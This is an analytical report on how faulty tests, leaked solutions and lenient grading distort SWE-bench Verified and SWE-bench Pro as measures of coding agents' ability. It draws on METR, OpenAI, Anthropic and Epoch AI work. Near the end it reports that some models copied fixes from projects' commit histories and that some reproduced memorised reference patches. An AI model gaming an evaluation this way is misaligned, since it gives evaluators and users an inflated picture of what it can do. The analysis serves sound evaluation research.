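Across the 19 agents, those that spent a larger share of their steps on checking tended to resolve more issues, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Better models may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking causes success. One agent resolved 78% of the issues and spent almost no steps on checks. Comparing agents on the same issue is more informative because this holds difficulty constant. On the 416 issues that some agents resolved and others didn't, the successful agents took an average of 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. But each agent's failed attempts were longer than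 its successful ones, because it took more steps on harder issues.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that better feedback helps. With the reviewing agent they tested, OpenHands resolved 24 of 108 issues that it had failed before. In six of the 24, it had failed because it misread the output of a test or of an attempt to reproduce the bug. Some of the 24 might have been resolved on a second attempt without the reviewer. But OpenHands with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and no reviewer resolved only seven of the 108, which suggests that the gain wasn't just luck.

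### METR's messiness score

METR combined several of these difficulties into one number. It listed 16 features that make a task "messier", and gave each of its longer tasks one point for every feature present. The features include:

- The task provides no way to check the answer before submitting it.
- The agent has to find information that it couldn't be expected to know.
- A typical mistake early on would permanently lower the achievable score.
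- The instructions leave out part of what the scoring depends on.
- The surroundings change even if the agent does nothing.

The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR then calculated how much better or worse models did on each task than its length predicted. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If two tasks take people equally long, models would therefore have a success rate about 32 points lower on one with a messiness score of 6 than on one with a score of 2. The R² is 0.25, so messiness explains about a quarter of the variation that length doesn't explain.

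METR warns that the list is somewhat biased against the models of the time, because METR chose features it expected to affect models' performance, and all of them make tasks harder. The score may therefore overstate how much messiness matters in general, and may be less predictive for much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, and very few short tasks had a high score, so the result provides little evidence about messy tasks that are quick for people.

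The gap in success rates between messier and less messy tasks did not grow as models improved. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half.

METR did not score the issues in SWE-bench Verified. By its definitions, nearly all of them would get a point for coming from real work and another for hiding the tests, and none would get the point for needing a human grader. A feature that all issues share can't explain why a model resolves one and fails another, so the score is probably more useful for comparing SWE-bench Verified with other kinds of work than for predicting failures within it.

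### Scrambled file names

In one experiment, METR made a task messier and found that people became slower while o1 did better. The original task was to answer a question using documents in nested folders, such as "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" For the messier version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final". It also removed the report's name from the question and said only that the answer was in one of the documents.

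| Version | Human time | o1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 minutes | 34% |
| Scrambled names, no report named | 53 minutes | 50% |

METR's formula instead predicts a lower success rate for longer tasks. With o1's 39-minute horizon and the slope from the earlier example, it gives about 60% for a 24-minute task and 43% for a 53-minute one.

The explanation is that the original question called the document the "AR report", when its name was the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing, and then guessed. In the second version, it had no name to search for, so it looked through the documents more broadly and found the right one more often. People probably had little trouble recognizing the ARA report as the one in the question, but in the second version they no longer had meaningful file names to help them.

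METR scrambled the file names and changed the question at the same time. The scrambled names probably caused most of the extra time people needed, and the new question probably caused most of o1's improvement. Scrambling the names alone might not have helped o1 at all.

The improvement could also be partly luck. METR made about a hundred runs across the two versions. If it divided them equally, a difference of 16 points is only about 1.6 standard errors. The experiment covers a single task, which involves searching documents rather than repairing code. But o1's mistake resembles the one in pylint-6386, where the agent searched for a word from the issue and ended up in the wrong file.

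## How do faulty tests, leaked solutions and lenient grading distort the comparison?

Faulty tests add failures that probably have little to do with how long an engineer would need. These failures distort the comparison most for the strongest models, which have few others. Leaked solutions remove failures, and whether this strengthens or weakens the link with engineer time depends on whether the memorized fixes are mainly easy or hard ones. Lenient grading hides failures, since maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

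### Tests that reject correct fixes

Brand and Denain judged 14 of the 40 unsolved issues they checked to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 issues that all five leading submissions failed are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the rate also to issues that only one or two of the five solved raises the estimate to 10%. They settled on a range of 5% to 10%, or 25 to 50 issues. The upper end seems high, since an issue that some agent has solved is less likely to be invalid than one that none has.

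A later audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 issues that o3, the company's 2025 reasoning model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each issue independently, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or issue text for about 82 of the 138 issues (59.4%), or 16% of the benchmark.

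In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required a particular way of writing the fix. In pylint-4551, a user wants a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a working fix without a function called `get_annotation` fails with an import error.

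In another 26, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for behavior the issue text didn't describe. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three problems with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The issue text describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing root correctly but still failed the tests.

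The annotators estimated only how long the fix would take, so their estimates can't predict failures caused by having to guess a function's name.

METR's evidence suggests that tests wrongly reject patches less often than OpenAI's figure implies. METR showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and with only 27 issues, the true share could plausibly be as high as 19%. Maintainers also turn down many patches that work, so some of the patches they rejected may have fixed the problem. OpenAI audited only issues that a strong model struggled with, where faulty tests should be most common. Still, METR's result suggests that most failures of 2024 and 2025 models were real.

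### More faulty issues than failures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over five trials. That is an average of 20 failures among the 500 issues, compared with 15 in the run by Vals AI. The difference of five issues is only 1% of the benchmark, but it is a quarter of the failures in Anthropic's trials.

Both counts are below the lowest estimate of the number of faulty issues. The table shows what share of a model's failures would come from faulty issues if the model failed every faulty issue. The failure counts come from the Vals AI leaderboard.

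| Model | Failures | If 25 issues are faulty | If 50 are | If 82 are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 228 | 11% | 22% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 17% | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 118 | 21% | 42% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | 44% | 88% | All |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25 | All | All | All |

These shares are upper limits, because strong models pass many of the flawed issues. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 issues in the Vals AI run, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Even if Brand and Denain would call only 25 issues invalid, it must have passed at least 10 of them. The reviewers may sometimes have been too strict. The model may also have guessed what the tests required from the conventions of the surrounding code, or memorized the developers' fix.

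Faulty issues lower the time label's AUC in proportion to their share of the failures. If faults are equally common in every time bucket, the label separates a strong model's failures on faulty issues from its successes no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. If the AUC for genuine failures is 0.67, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, and 70% of the failures come from faulty issues, the overall AUC is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.55.

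That is the average AUC for the seven models that score 95% or more. They fail about 21 issues each, so about 15 faulty issues could explain why the label barely predicts which issues they fail. For Claude Opus 4.5, which fails 118 issues, 15 faulty ones would lower the AUC only from about 0.69 to 0.67. Nobody seems to have published an audit of the issues that the 2026 models still fail, so faults are only a possible explanation. But 15 issues is 3% of the benchmark, and both audits found a larger share of faulty issues than that.

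Faults may be more common in some time buckets than in others. When OpenAI built the benchmark, its quality check removed a much larger share of the long issues than of the short ones. If the faults it missed are also more common among long issues, they add failures there and make the link with human time look stronger than it is. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 passes all 45 issues estimated to take more than an hour and fails only shorter ones, so none of those 45 is impossible to pass.

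Technical problems can also cause failures unrelated to the time an engineer would need. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published Brand and Denain's analysis, runs only the 484 issues it has validated on its own systems. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Solutions that models have seen before

Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain. The fixes are in the projects' later code, which is public and commonly used as training data.

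OpenAI noticed signs of leaked solutions when GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for django-14725, for example, require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the suggestion that Django might have added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1.

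OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every issue in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to try different prompts. All three could reproduce details of some fixes:

- GPT-5.2 received part of one sentence from django-11451 and produced the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in astropy-13236 and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
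- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of django-11099 and reproduced the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

GPT-5 was given the reference patches and could have revealed parts of them to the models being tested, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the strongest cases. The examples are convincing evidence that the tested models had seen some of the fixes before. But OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 fixes each model could reproduce, or how many issues each model would have failed to fix if it had not seen the solutions.

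*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues found models recalling file paths up to 76% of the time for files in the benchmark and up to 53% for files outside it. Remembering the right file saves some searching, but the agent still has to work out the change.

A solution can also leak through the issue. The same paper cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found the solution already in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. Such leaks should distort the comparison with human time less than memorised fixes do, since an engineer can read the same suggestion and finish sooner.

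### Does recall weaken the link with human time?

Memorized fixes hardly change how well the time label predicts failure if a model is equally likely to have memorized the fix for any issue it would otherwise fail. Suppose a model with no memorized fixes failed 12% of the shortest issues, 25% of the middle ones and 60% of those in the 1-to-4-hour bucket, as Claude Opus 4.5 did. If it had memorized the fixes for half of the issues it failed in each group, these rates would fall to 6%, 13% and 30%.

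If recalling leaked solutions removed half the failures in each bucket, the gap in solve rates between the shortest bucket and the 1-to-4-hour bucket would shrink from 48 points to 24. But failure would still be five times as common in the longer bucket, and the time label's AUC for predicting failure would fall only from 0.67 to 0.65. Even if recall removed 85% of the failures, the AUC would be 0.63. This kind of recall narrows the differences in solve rates between buckets, but it can't by itself explain an average AUC of 0.55 for the strongest models.

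If models recall short fixes more often than long ones, leaked solutions would strengthen the measured link between engineer time and model failure. The three fixes that models reproduce in OpenAI's examples are all small, and a model can probably memorise two lines more easily than two hundred. Leaked solutions would weaken the link if models recalled fixes for hard issues more often, because there would be fewer failures among the issues with longer time estimates.

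Some evidence suggests that one model remembered harder issues. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%, Anthropic describes using a Claude model to compare each generated patch with the reference patch and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised the reference. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every problem that these checks flagged for any of the models and recalculated the scores, repeating this with stricter and looser thresholds.

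As Anthropic put back more of the flagged problems, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell, while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged problems were therefore harder than average for the two weaker models but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder ones.

A stronger model would also do better on hard problems without remembering them, and its correct patches would sometimes resemble the developers'. Anthropic concludes that memorisation doesn't explain Mythos Preview's improvement. The model scored 13.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark, and the lead shrank by at most 3.5 points at Anthropic's main threshold. It also improved on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data.

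This method probably misses memorised solutions to short issues. When a fix takes two lines, two competent programmers may write the same patch, and Anthropic told the checking model to disregard such overlap. A long patch with the same helper functions and comments as the original is much stronger evidence of memorisation. Harder problems may therefore be flagged more often partly because memorisation is easier to detect in them. Anthropic did not break down the flagged problems by the time an engineer would need, which would help show whether memorisation weakens the link between that time and the model's failures.

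A model can also pass a faulty test from memory. One that remembers `edit_only` passes a test that an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen an issue in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details missing from its text. Whether a model solves a flawed issue may therefore depend more on what it remembers than on how long the fix would take a person.

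### Passing patches that maintainers reject

The tests can also be too easy to pass. SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Brand and Denain cite Wang and colleagues, who ran all of a project's tests and found that some passing patches broke other parts of the project.

METR's March 2026 study measured how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, without being told whether a patch came from a person or an AI. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected.

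Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 of the developers' original fixes, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this correction, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

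The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to patches that broke other code or did not solve the problem. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models.

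METR fitted its time-horizon curve to both sets of results, again using the time labels.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon is overstated roughly sevenfold relative to maintainer review. The exact horizons are uncertain, and the two-minute ones are extrapolated, since the shortest assigned task length was 3.9 minutes. METR considers the large drop in horizon under maintainer review its most reliable finding here, but says it can't tell from the data whether horizons also grow more slowly under that review.

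A drop this large could occur even if maintainers rejected patches at the same rate for short and long issues. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes the tests on 83% of the shortest issues. If maintainers rejected 45% of its passing patches at every issue length, its merge rate would be 46% even on the shortest issues, and its 50% horizon would be shorter than any issue in the benchmark.

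In that example, stricter grading would also make the time label a worse predictor if the added rejections were unrelated to patch length. They would add about 158 failures to the model's 150, and the label's AUC would fall from 0.66 to 0.58. Lenient tests would then overstate how well human time predicts whether a project would accept the model's patch. If maintainers reject long patches more often, which seems plausible because there is more in them to object to, the AUC would fall less or might even rise. METR did not publish merge rates by time bucket, so we can't tell whether they do.

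The time labels are also a poor match for the maintainers' standard, because they leave out the work of getting a fix through review. An engineer would probably need longer than the labels indicate to write a patch the maintainers would accept, so the maintainer-based horizons in the table are probably too short. METR asked the maintainers how long they would take to write each fix properly from scratch. Those estimates would be better to compare with the maintainers' decisions, but METR's published horizons use OpenAI's buckets.

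### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its repository and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task, and 249 were found to be broken based on their reviews.

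In about 69 of these tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers judged the main problem to be tests that let incomplete fixes through, which makes the tasks too easy to pass. In the other 180 or so, the main problem is likely to make a correct solution fail. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, which means 144 failures. As on SWE-bench Verified, there are more tasks that may wrongly fail a model than tasks that the best model failed.

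Models can also look up solutions they have not memorized. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 still includes SWE-bench Pro but no longer SWE-bench Verified.

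These flaws also affect the search for better predictors. Broken tasks may have caused some of the SWE-bench Pro failures that Ge and colleagues could not predict, which would make features of an issue look less informative than they are.
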